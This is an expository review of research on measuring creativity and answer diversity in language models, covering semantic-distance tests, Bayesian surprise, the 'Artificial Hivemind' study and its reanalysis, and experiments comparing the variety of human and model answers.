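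Distance also doesn't measure how often other people, or the same model, give an answer. A model that produced the same seven unrelated nouns in every conversation would get the same high score each time on the Divergent Association Task. Distance doesn't show whether an answer makes sense, either. In a word task that Beaty and Johnson describe, people's answers were closest to the prompt when they were told to give common answers, further away when told to be creative, and furthest when told to answer at random.

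In *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2024) found that some models beat the human average on the Divergent Association Task, though not highly creative people. But a program can score well without understanding anything. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) made 500 lists of ten nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database. None of the model families they tested scored higher than these lists at any temperature. Most families' scores rose when the prompt simply told them to maximise the test score.

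Nakajima and colleagues therefore propose a version with a cue. The model must name ten nouns that differ from one another but all relate to a word such as "unity". Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers for that word included "fragmentation" and "coalition". One score measures how far apart the answers are and another measures how close they are to the cue, so random nouns fail on the second. Smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and varied less.

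### Why improbability is not enough

Random text also scores highest on measures of unpredictability. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, random sequences compressed less than either human or model writing. A page of random letters may startle a reader at first, but each new line will not be surprising, even though it is as improbable as the first.

Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define surprise by its effect on an observer's beliefs. The observer begins with several hypotheses $M$ about the world and a probability for each, then updates these probabilities after seeing data $D$. Bayesian surprise measures how far the beliefs have moved:

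$$S = \sum_M P(M \mid D) \log_2 \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)}$$

Their standard example, retold in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, is a television that suddenly shows static. The first moment greatly surprises the viewer, who expected a programme and now believes that something is broken. After that, each new pattern of dots is extremely improbable but changes nothing the viewer believes.

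A made-up detective story shows the difference between surprisal and Bayesian surprise. A reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the butler is guilty and a 10% chance that the gardener is. Then a clue appears that had a 1% chance of turning up if the butler did it and an 81% chance if the gardener did. The reader's beliefs switch to 10% for the butler and 90% for the gardener, a Bayesian surprise of about 2.5 bits. If the next sentence mentions a random six-digit telephone number, the number has a surprisal of about 20 bits but a Bayesian surprise of zero, because it doesn't change the reader's beliefs about who is guilty.

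*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* divides surprisal into Bayesian surprise and a remainder, which measures how improbable the observation still is given the updated beliefs. Most of the clue's surprisal of about 3.5 bits is Bayesian surprise, while the surprisal of the telephone number and the later static is all remainder. The paper also explains that surprise fades with repetition because an identical observation changes the observer's beliefs less once they have been updated. A model's "serendipity" may therefore surprise a user the first time but not the fifth.

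Bayesian surprise is hard to calculate for a real story, because it depends on which outcomes a reader had in mind and how likely each one seemed. A more direct method is to ask readers how surprising they found the story. Creativity researchers have long used panels of judges to rate creative work, including poems, and Beaty and Johnson note that researchers give these judges little guidance about what counts as creative. Such ratings take meaning into account, but they depend on what the judges have already read, so a judge who sees only one story from a model can't know that fifty others end the same way.

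In Sui's study, surprisal was a very weak predictor of a sentence's quality, as rated by a model trained on experts' preferences. Sentences with higher surprisal tended to get higher ratings, but the average correlations were only 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text. In about a third of the comparisons, quality rose with surprisal up to a point and then fell. The peak was 2.0 standard deviations above average surprisal for human writing and 1.5 for model writing. This curve explained less than 1% more of the variation in quality than a straight line did.

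## Do different models give the same answers?

Different models often give similar answers to open questions, but the usual measurements can make their ideas look more alike than they are. The best-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), reports that a single model repeats itself when asked the same question again, and that different models also give similar responses to one another. Jiang and colleagues consider the similarity between models the more serious problem, because it means that combining several models may add little variety. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the study in 2026 and concluded that it does not establish a hivemind, although some of the similarity remains under their stricter tests.

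### The Infinity-Chat experiment

Jiang and colleagues took their questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They started with 37,426 short English requests and had GPT-4o pick out those with many valid answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended queries. About 58% ask for creative content and 15% for help with brainstorming.

The main experiment used 100 of these queries. Three people rated each query, and the majority considered 89 of them open-ended. In about 19% of the ratings, however, the rater thought the query had fewer than three reasonable answers, so some of the repetition may come from the queries themselves. Responses were only slightly more varied for queries that at least one rater thought had more than 20 answers, with an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the rest.

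Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail, mostly the largest or strongest from each major developer. Each model answered every query 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers then turned the responses into embeddings with an OpenAI model and averaged the cosine similarity over pairs of responses.

The average similarity between a single model's responses to the same query exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and query, and 0.9 for 44%. Random pairs of responses to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a decoding method that discards any token whose probability falls below a set fraction of the top token's. Even with min-p and a temperature of 2, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8.

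Average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from different companies also gave similar answers: DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model from Alibaba and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Some responses also shared exact wording. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave an identical nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth, though models from the same developer are more likely to share training data and methods.

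For each query, Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 responses from the 25 models and selected the 50 most similar to one another. On average, these 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinctive answer, they would all have come from the same model.

The prompt that drew the most attention was "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of all 1,250 responses in two dimensions and saw two clusters. The larger one centred on time as a river and the smaller on time as a weaver.

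### Can automated raters recognise equally good answers?

The same study tested reward models, which preference tuning often uses to predict how highly people would rate a response. If two answers are equally good but the reward model scores one higher, training will make that answer more common.

To see how often people disagree, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each item. This produced 31,250 judgements: 18,750 quality ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 and 12,500 choices between two responses to the same query. The researchers compared these judgements with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models whose perplexity served as a rating. All three types of score followed the average human rating less closely when the responses were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

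Part of this drop would occur with any imperfect rater. When responses are similar in quality, random rating errors are larger relative to the real differences, so the correlation falls. A weak correlation also doesn't show that reward models favour the most common answer, as they would have to if they were the reason models converge. The result does show that automated scores are a poor guide for choosing between good alternatives.

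### One river and a long tail

Schaeffer and colleagues first checked the claim about two clusters. They used 750 metaphors about time that they had collected from 15 newer models, and 2,150 from the original study that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. The shared metaphors came from 43 open models, a different selection from the 25 in the published plot.

A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in an embedding. Here the two dimensions kept 35% of the variance in the new responses and 18% in the original ones, so responses that look close together on the plot may be far apart in the full space. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore ran three clustering methods on the embeddings. For the original responses, one method found four clusters, another found five and the third found more than 40. With coarser settings, two of the methods found exactly two. The number of clusters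 depends heavily on the method, so it is weak evidence of how many metaphors the models used.

Schaeffer and colleagues got a clearer answer by having Claude Fable 5 read both sets of responses and record everything each one compared time to.

| Time is compared to | New responses (15 models) | Original responses (43 models) |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |
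| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some responses list several metaphors. Those lists also contain most of the sculptors, thieves and weavers found in the new responses. Of the 1,995 original responses with a single metaphor, 92% used the river and only 13 used weaving. A separate run of the labelling model, given the texts without the earlier labels, matched those labels on whether a river was present for 198 of 200 responses. People did not check most of the labels, but a river is easy to recognise.

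The responses therefore have one dominant metaphor, which appears in nine out of ten, and many rare ones. That is less variety than two sizeable clusters would represent, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute the concentration. But the rare metaphors show that the models can produce alternatives. The original responses contain 78 different comparisons, even excluding one model that answered with long brainstorming lists.

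Responses about time are also unusually uniform when ideas are counted. For each of their twelve topics, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label each of 100 responses with a single main idea. They did this twice, with different samples, and averaged the results. The table shows seven of the topics.

| Topic | Share of responses with the most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
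| Change | 72% | 1.6 |
| Time | 68% | 1.6 |
| The Internet | 63% | 2.4 |
| Love | 41% | 3.3 |
| Friendship | 36% | 2.8 |
| Food | 24% | 4.3 |
| Nature | 23% | 4.9 |

The figure for time is lower than the 80.5% for rivers because the two were labelled separately, under different rules. The effective numbers also leave out ideas that appeared in fewer than ten responses, so they understate the variety among rare ideas. Across the twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 39% of responses on average, far below the figure for time. Still, nearly a quarter of the responses about nature used the same metaphor, though there is no obvious limit to the number of possible ones.

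### What should similarity be compared with?

The main dispute is over what a similarity of 0.8 means. Jiang and colleagues compared it only with the similarity between responses to different queries, which is typically about 0.11. By that comparison, 0.8 looks exceptionally high, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that only one in 2,000 pairs of responses to different queries scores as high.

But responses to different prompts have almost nothing in common. One might introduce an imaginary religion while the other explains what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Two responses to the same prompt share a topic, and usually a length and tone, which makes them more similar even if a person wrote one and a model wrote the other. So if models' responses to the same prompt are more alike than unrelated pairs, that shows only that the models stayed on topic.

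A better baseline is the similarity between responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated this baseline in two ways from the original study's responses. For 50 prompts, they used an algorithm to cluster the embeddings and found a median similarity of 0.72 between responses from different clusters. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each of 100 responses without using embeddings, and found a median similarity of 0.70 between responses with different ideas. The two methods could easily have disagreed, so their similar results make the estimate more credible.

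| Pairs of responses to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs in the original study, with min-p | 81% | 61% |
| Pairs from different clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs with different labelled ideas | 54% | 20% |

A similarity above 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that two responses share an idea, since more than half of the pairs with different ideas also reach it. The original study's pairs passed the 0.8 threshold 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different labelled ideas. The original figures are for min-p sampling, and they are at least as high with ordinary sampling. The higher rates at 0.8 suggest that many of the models' responses to the same prompt share an idea, although fewer than the comparison with unrelated queries implied.

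The stricter baseline may be too high. It consists entirely of model responses, so if all models write in a similar style, that style also raises the similarity between responses with different ideas. Models would then converge more than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate. But they found that style alone adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ. Responses to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. Whether style matters more within a topic is unknown, because measuring that would require responses from people.

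The new baseline most weakens the evidence that different models give similar answers. Average similarity between pairs of models ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is almost the same as the similarity between responses with different ideas. The least similar pairs may therefore usually have different ideas, but the scores for the most similar pairs are harder to explain unless the models share ideas.

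An average also can't show how the ideas are distributed. Suppose two responses have a similarity of 0.88 if they share an idea and 0.70 if they don't. If three quarters of the responses share one idea and each of the others has its own, the average is about 0.80. The average could be the same if every response expressed one idea in looser paraphrases. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained 0.805 within their own newer models, so they confirm the original measurement but dispute what it means.

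The finding that the 50 most similar responses came from about eight models needs a baseline as well. If all 25 models wrote in exactly the same way, a random draw of 50 responses from the 1,250 would contain this many models on average:

$$25\left(1-\frac{\binom{1200}{50}}{\binom{1250}{50}}\right) \approx 25 \times 0.875 \approx 21.9$$

The fraction is the probability that the draw misses a given model. Eight models is closer to the 1 expected if the models were completely distinct than to the 22 expected from a random draw. The formula is only a rough guide, because the 50 most similar responses are not a random draw. Nobody has measured how many of 25 truly varied writers would appear among the 50 most similar responses to the same queries.

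### Similar ideas in different words

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding similarity with human judgments. Eight people rated 90 pairs of responses from Infinity-Chat. Cosine similarity correlated at 0.42 with their ratings for similarity of meaning. A method that used the same embedding model but matched the texts sentence by sentence reached 0.61. One pair had a cosine similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave it 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity of form.

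Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures, ranging from meaning and vocabulary to the use of headings. They put the measures on a common scale with this formula:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

Each $D$ is the average distance between two responses to the same prompt from one model ($D_{\text{within}}$), two responses to the same prompt from different models ($D_{\text{between}}$), or two random responses from across all prompts and models ($D_{\text{random}}$). $N$ is 1 if responses from two models differ no more than responses from one model, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs. $N$ was 0.91 when distance was measured with embeddings, but only 0.34 with the word-overlap score BLEU. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". The models differed most in how they opened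 and closed a response.

The score of 0.91 needs the same caution as the original study's figures, because most random pairs answer unrelated prompts. For embeddings, the average distance was 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs. Responses from different models were on average 74% further apart than responses from the same model, but this gap looks small in the score because random pairs are so much further apart. Qiu and colleagues recommend using $N$ only to rank the measures and reading it alongside the raw distances.

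Other measurements also show that responses from the same model are more alike than responses from different models. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 open models 390 prompts in 13 languages, 50 times each. The average similarity was 0.857 within a model and 0.750 between models. Averaged over the models, similarity was higher within a model for every prompt. A user who wants a different answer should therefore do better by switching models than by asking the same one again. Some of the difference may come from length and format, since the models' average responses ranged from about 1,000 to 4,600 characters, and five models' text included a thinking trace.

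Different models may also agree on their first answer but differ in later ones. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly produce ranked lists under different wordings and temperatures. It argues that a broad question may first produce a familiar default, but further questioning can reveal alternatives that a model gives consistently and that distinguish it from other models. If so, studies that collect one answer per conversation underestimate how much the models differ. They still describe what most users see, since few people keep asking for more alternatives.

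Parikh's census of one-word replies doesn't rely on embeddings, so it is firmer evidence that different models give similar answers, at least when the request is as simple as naming a fruit.

### What Jiang and colleagues changed

In the version of the paper that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, Jiang and colleagues argued that preserving diversity would require changes to training, because the decoding method min-p had not removed the repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one decoding method's failure doesn't show that others would fail, and that Jiang and colleagues never showed that changing training would work better. They also point to a separate reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers, which found no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling. If min-p doesn't increase diversity, its failure here is uninformative. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own experiments,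 rewording the prompts did raise measured diversity.

Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply, but the current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious on each of these points. It describes the two clusters as visually prominent regions of a two-dimensional plot. It says the comparison with unrelated queries gives only a sense of scale and is "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". It calls decoding methods an important part of the solution and training another part. The similarity figures that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised are unchanged. The main text does not mention the reanalysis, so it is unclear whether the criticism prompted the new wording.

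### Collapse or a copy of human habit?

Neither side has human answers to the same queries, and the revision does not add them. Without them, the dominance of the river metaphor could mean that the models produce a much narrower range of ideas than people do, or that they accurately reproduce a human habit. People have compared time to a river at least since the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and English speakers routinely say that time flows. If 85% of people would also answer with a river, the models are conventional but no narrower than the public, whereas if only 30% would, the models have lost much of the variety in human writing.

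Similarity between models doesn't show which explanation is right, because models would give the same mix of answers whether they had all accurately copied the same population or all collapsed onto the same favourite. Asking one model the same question many times would distinguish the two. An accurate copy of the population would vary as much over 50 runs as 50 people do, while a collapsed model would vary less.

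When two models write the same slogan, that is only remarkable if people given the same request would seldom match. Two people who complete the phrase "as busy as a" will probably both say "bee", and nobody would conclude from this that they think alike in general.

The explanation also matters for Jiang and colleagues' worry that repeated exposure to similar outputs will make people think more alike. That worry is strongest if the models' outputs are less varied than the writing they replace. A model that reproduced human variety could still spread clichés, but its users would get roughly the same range of ideas as they would from other people.

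Collecting human answers has become harder now that many people write with language models. In a small pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three prompts. They suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions, so they did not use them as a baseline. Davey and colleagues avoided this problem by using existing answers from volunteers. These answers were less alike than those from different models, but the prompts did not come from Infinity-Chat.

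## Do people's answers vary more than models' answers?

Nearly every experiment that gave people and models the same open task found more variety among the people. The size of the difference depends on the task, who the people were, and whether the researchers compared them with many models or with one model asked many times. Some of these experiments also give evidence on whether models have lost human variety or merely copied human habits, a question the Hivemind dispute didn't settle.

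### First answers to simple questions

The One-Word Census gives the simplest comparison, because Parikh counted two answers as the same only if the words matched, apart from plurals and spelling variants. In 28 of the 96 categories, at least 80% of the 105 models' answers were the same. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% for tools. The most common answer made up 58% in the median category. The lowest share was 23%, for honesty in the virtue category.

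The one-word instruction does not seem to cause this. When Parikh asked for a tree without limiting the length, oak still came first in 95% of the replies. Models also don't simply pick the most common English word, since the modal answer was the most common of the available words in only 14 categories. The modal answer took 63% on average, compared with the 12% expected if models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to each word's frequency in English.

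Models that don't give the most common answer usually give the same second choice. When models named an inventor other than Edison, they named Tesla 95% of the time. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and broccoli made up 83% of the vegetable answers other than carrot.

Parikh compared the models' answers with those from a survey of American students from about 2004. The students had listed as many members of each category as they could, and Parikh used the first item on each list. Twenty categories appear in both sources. For the 14 categories with full distributions of the students' answers, Parikh also counted each model's most frequent answer as a single vote.

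| Measure | Models | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer, all model answers pooled (20 categories) | 69% | 36% |
| Number of answers with a share above 5% (20 categories) | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Share of the most common answer, one vote per model (14 categories) | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of answers, one vote per model (14 categories) | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The true gap is probably nearer to 69% against 36% than to the more extreme figures in the last two rows, which give each model one vote. Each student also counts once, but a student's first answer on one occasion is more like a random draw from a model than like that model's most common answer over eight runs. Taking one random answer from each model would, on average, give the same shares as the whole pool.

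The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. The gap was especially wide for trees, where 31% of the students said oak. The two exceptions were occupations and countries. The difference for occupations was marginal, with "doctor" making up about a third of the answers in both groups. For countries, two thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, while the models named it twice in 820 answers. People can give very uniform answers when they share a circumstance that makes one answer obvious.

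These results suggest that models don't accurately copy human habits, at least the habits of these students. The two groups had the same favourite answer in only five of the 14 categories with full data. Still, 92% of the models' answers were ones that at least one student had also given. The models used a much narrower range of answers than the students and often favoured different ones. Tomato, for example, was the first vegetable named by 11% of the students but made up only 0.2% of the models' answers. Models may have rarely chosen tomato because it is botanically a fruit, but that cannot explain why they also left out the orange.

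### Creativity tests

Naming a tree takes no imagination, so the census cannot show how much answers vary when a task requires it. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 online participants the Alternate Uses Task, the Divergent Association Task and Forward Flow. In Forward Flow, the test-taker starts from a word such as "candle" and gives the next word that comes to mind, then the word that follows from that one, up to 20 words. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.

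For their main analysis, Wenger and Kenett kept one model from each of seven developers, so that including several versions of Llama would not make the models look more alike. They used semantic distance to score each response for originality and to measure how far apart two models' or two people's responses were. The effect size in the last column is the difference between the average distances divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 or more counts as large.

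| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between two models | Distance between two people | Effect size for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

If the distances follow bell curves of equal width, an effect size of 2.2 means that answers from a random pair of people are further apart than answers from a random pair of models about 94% of the time, and an effect size of 1.4 means this happens about 84% of the time. The originality scores differ far less, and people score higher on one of the three tests, so someone who read a single response from each group would have little reason to expect such a gap in variety.

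Part of the gap on the Alternate Uses Task may come from how the uses are worded. Wenger and Kenett noticed that models wrote longer phrases than people, and adjusted the prompt until the lengths were similar. When they compared only the one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, and the effect size fell to 1.1. The other two tests ask for a fixed number of single words, so wording cannot explain their results. They also told the models to be as novel and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score. This raised the models' distance on the Alternate Uses Task to 0.576 but did not close the gap.

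Seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. The paper's tiny p-values overstate the certainty of the result because they assume the pairs are independent. But the effect sizes are large enough that this problem is unlikely to reverse the direction of the result.

### Plots and metaphors

Models repeat surprisingly specific details even in longer texts, which offer more ways to differ. In Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up*, a lost man asks a policeman for directions, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 continue the story 100 times from the man's question. The policeman told him to take the second left in 50 continuations and the second right in 18. Sixteen continuations used a bakery as a landmark. None resembled Kafka's ending.

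Xu and colleagues then built a score for how rarely a plot element recurs. They cut a story into short segments and had a model write 20 new continuations from each point. If $p_{i,j}$ is the share of continuations from point $j$ that contain something like segment $i$, the segment's score is

$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j \log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.9, recurrences count for more when the model was given less of the story. Segments written by people scored more than 6 points higher than segments by Llama 3 across 50 stories from a Reddit forum and 50 summaries of television episodes.

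This number is hard to interpret for two reasons. In an example from the paper, segments score either 13.82 or 3.00, which are the negative natural logarithms of one in a million and one in twenty. The method apparently replaces a share of zero with one in a million, although 20 continuations are too few to distinguish one in a million from one in fifty. Much of the gap therefore reflects how many segments never recurred. The larger problem is that Xu and colleagues compared the human stories only with models' continuations, not with other people's stories. The score shows that people write plots that models seldom produce, but it doesn't measure how much people differ from one another. A thousand people could all write the same plot and score highly if models never wrote it.

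There is better evidence that models share plots. When Xu and colleagues scored Llama 3's stories against continuations by GPT-4, the scores rose by only 0.6 points for television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit stories. Most of what recurred in Llama 3's stories also recurred in GPT-4's.

D K and Hatzel (2026) did compare people with people in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They took 44 prompts from the same Reddit forum, along with pairs of stories that users had posted within 15 minutes of each other, which left little time for one writer to borrow from the other. Ten models wrote two stories for each prompt. Raters saw a reference story and two candidates, and chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference.

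Two people judged each of 100 such sets and agreed on 86% of them. When the reference was by one model and the candidates were by another model and a person, they picked the other model's story 91% of the time. When the reference was by a person, they picked the model's story over another person's 73% of the time, although there were only 11 of these sets. D K and Hatzel then judged tens of thousands of sets with an automatic method that had matched the human raters 82% of the time. When the reference was by a person, this method picked the other human story in 31% of cases. For most of the larger models, it matched two stories by the same model between 80% and 90% of the time.

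That last comparison is uneven because it sets two runs of one model against two different people. A fairer test measures how often a model's story is closer to a person's story than to another model-written story. This happened in only 9% to 17% of cases.

If models write something close to the average story, a person's story should resemble a model's more than another person's. Suppose human stories scatter around an average with a variance of $\sigma^2$, and a model always writes the average. A human story then has an expected squared distance of $\sigma^2$ from the model's story and $2\sigma^2$ from another human story, even though the model hasn't copied anyone. D K and Hatzel reach a similar conclusion about the strongest models, but they used only human stories with at least 100 upvotes, so their writers may have been more inventive than most.

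Researchers have also tried to recreate human variety by having a model play many people. For *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) collected creative metaphors from native and non-native English speakers, some of whom received ideas from a chatbot. They then gave three models each participant's age, sex, education, first language and other details, and had the models write metaphors as that person. The table shows the average similarity between each metaphor in a pool and the centre of the pool's other metaphors on the same topic.

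| Who wrote the metaphors | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Non-native speakers without AI | 0.40 |
| Native speakers without AI | 0.42 |
| Native speakers with ideas from AI | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the participants | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini as the participants | 0.70 |

Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human pool, including the one from people who had taken ideas from a chatbot. Claude's pool was the most diverse of the three models' and had 75% of the diversity of the pool from people who wrote unaided. When Claude wrote in each participant's own language and the answers were then translated, the similarity among them fell to 0.53. Higher temperatures brought similarity in the simulations to about 0.50. GPT-4o mini went lower at one setting, but one word in seven was gibberish. Some of the remaining gap may come from the uniform style of a single model.

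People also vary more than models when they list words. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) used a test in which participants name words that begin with a given letter. No simulated group came close to the human participants in variety. The most varied one, simulated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226 different words.

### How good are the human baselines?

A human baseline can make the gap between people and models look too large or too small. If participants paste in chatbot answers, the gap will look too small, because those answers resemble the models' and each other. Schaeffer and colleagues had to abandon their pilot for this reason. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their 114 participants for answering suspiciously fast or failing attention checks. They also compared the rest with people who had taken the same tests in person before chatbots became common. The earlier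 group's answers varied slightly more on the Alternate Uses Task and slightly less on the other two tests, so hidden chatbot use is unlikely to have changed the result much.

The students in the census comparison certainly had no chatbots, but they were similar in age and education and lived in one country. Parikh expects a broader population to give more varied answers. It is harder to judge the effect of the students knowing they would list more items, which might have made them less careful about the first one, or of their answering two decades before the models did. The shared categories also have unusually obvious answers, since the models' favourite takes 69% in these 20, compared with a median of 58% across all 96. Parikh therefore treats the students as a reference point rather than a matched experiment.

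Instructions may also affect how much people's answers vary. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) argue in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* that identical instructions make people behave more alike, so studies with paid participants understate how much people differ. To study people who had been given no instructions, they collected 2,523 sets of highlights across 120 documents from a website where readers highlight passages for their own use. They also asked 18 models to rank the sentences in each document by importance.

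For a typical document of 70 sentences, the comparison used sets of 14 sentences. Two readers' sets had about 4.1 sentences in common, while those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Many of these matches occur because both members of a pair favour sentences of a certain length or position. After a correction for this, the two readers shared 0.6 sentences more than expected, and the two models shared 2.8 more. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed more than most pairs of models do. The median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers, and pairs of the smallest models agreed about as much as readers did.

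The comparison also treated models and readers differently. Nakayashiki and Watanabe took each model's 14 top-ranked sentences but a random 14 from everything a reader had marked. When they put GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 through the readers' procedure, the gap halved. Readers also had their own reasons for reading, whereas every model received the same request. The study shows how much people differ when left to themselves, but it can't show how much instructions would have narrowed their choices because it had no group of instructed readers. Selecting sentences is also a very different task from inventing a story.

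### Would one person repeat themselves too?

When one model answers the same question many times, its answers differ only because of chance. This makes it more like one person than a crowd, as *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) also notes, and one person may also give repetitive answers.

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that models' answers to a personality test varied more than people's. People who took the test twice gave almost the same answers, while the models' answers shifted from one run to the next. But people are supposed to give stable answers about their own personality, so the result may not apply to requests for a metaphor or a story.

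Murthy, Ullman and Hu had data closer to what is needed. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), they used an experiment in which people chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and did so twice. This makes it possible to compare the difference between one person's two answers, $\Delta E_{\text{internal}}$, with the average difference between different people's answers, $\Delta E_{\text{population}}$. For each word, the score averages the gap between them over all $S$ people:

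$$d = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\left|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)\right|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The score is zero if a person's second answer differs from the first by as much as a stranger's answer would. People's average score was above zero, at 15.82, because each person's two colours were usually closer to each other than to other people's colours. Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 participants with each model, using different temperatures and descriptions of imaginary people. No model scored close to the human average.

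A model can score low even when its answers vary. In a second test, people and models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Two people agreed about half the time, and two participants simulated by a model agreed about as often or less. But the people fell into groups that seemed to hold different concepts. The simulated participants mostly did not, so their disagreement didn't seem to come from consistent points of view. All ten models had only seven billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

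Chance contributed little variation when GPT-5 mini repeatedly answered survey questions as the same described person in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). The variance in its answers was about 12% of the variance that remained among real people after accounting for everything in the description, ranging from 4.5% for life satisfaction to 31.5% for loyalty towards leaders. A model may not vary at all, even at a temperature of 1. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), which tested how people interpret words such as "only", the model gave the highest possible rating every time a sentence contained "only".

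*Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing repeated answers from one person in creative work. It compared 467 applicants for a Master's degree in China with five models from 2023 on 13 tasks, two of which asked for two different stories. Judges who did not know who wrote the stories rated one person's two stories as more different from each other than one model's two, except for Claude on one task. This suggests that the gap is not only due to comparing many people with one model. But the applicants knew that their stories had to differ and could remember the first while writing the second. The models could also draw on their first story, because they wrote both in one reply.

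Repeated sampling has no exact human equivalent, because a person asked the same question fifty times remembers their earlier answers. The census and Wenger and Kenett's study largely avoid this problem by comparing many people with many models. Their results show that models are alike as a group, regardless of how one person would answer a second time.

### High scores with repeated words

Answers can each score high even when they vary little from one another. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), a review of studies up to June 2026, found that models beat the average person on tests of divergent thinking in most comparisons, with effect sizes of about 0.5 to 2.6. It also reports that the best people remain ahead and that some of the models' advantage depends on producing more ideas.

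The Divergent Association Task asks for ten unrelated words. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025, using 500 lists from each model. Several models beat the human average. At its highest temperature, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. But the test does not penalise repeating words across lists, and "microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists and "elephant" in 60%. A later version, GPT-4 Turbo, included "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of lists.

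The top half of the people had a higher average score than any model. This comparison favors the people somewhat, because it excludes their lower scores but includes all of a model's lists. It still shows that many people score higher than a model that beats the average person.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a less favourable result for models in *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*. Across about 10,000 human observations and nearly 200,000 model tests, models were no more creative than people on average, and people did better among the highest scores. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in 2026 as *Human versus Machine Creativity*.

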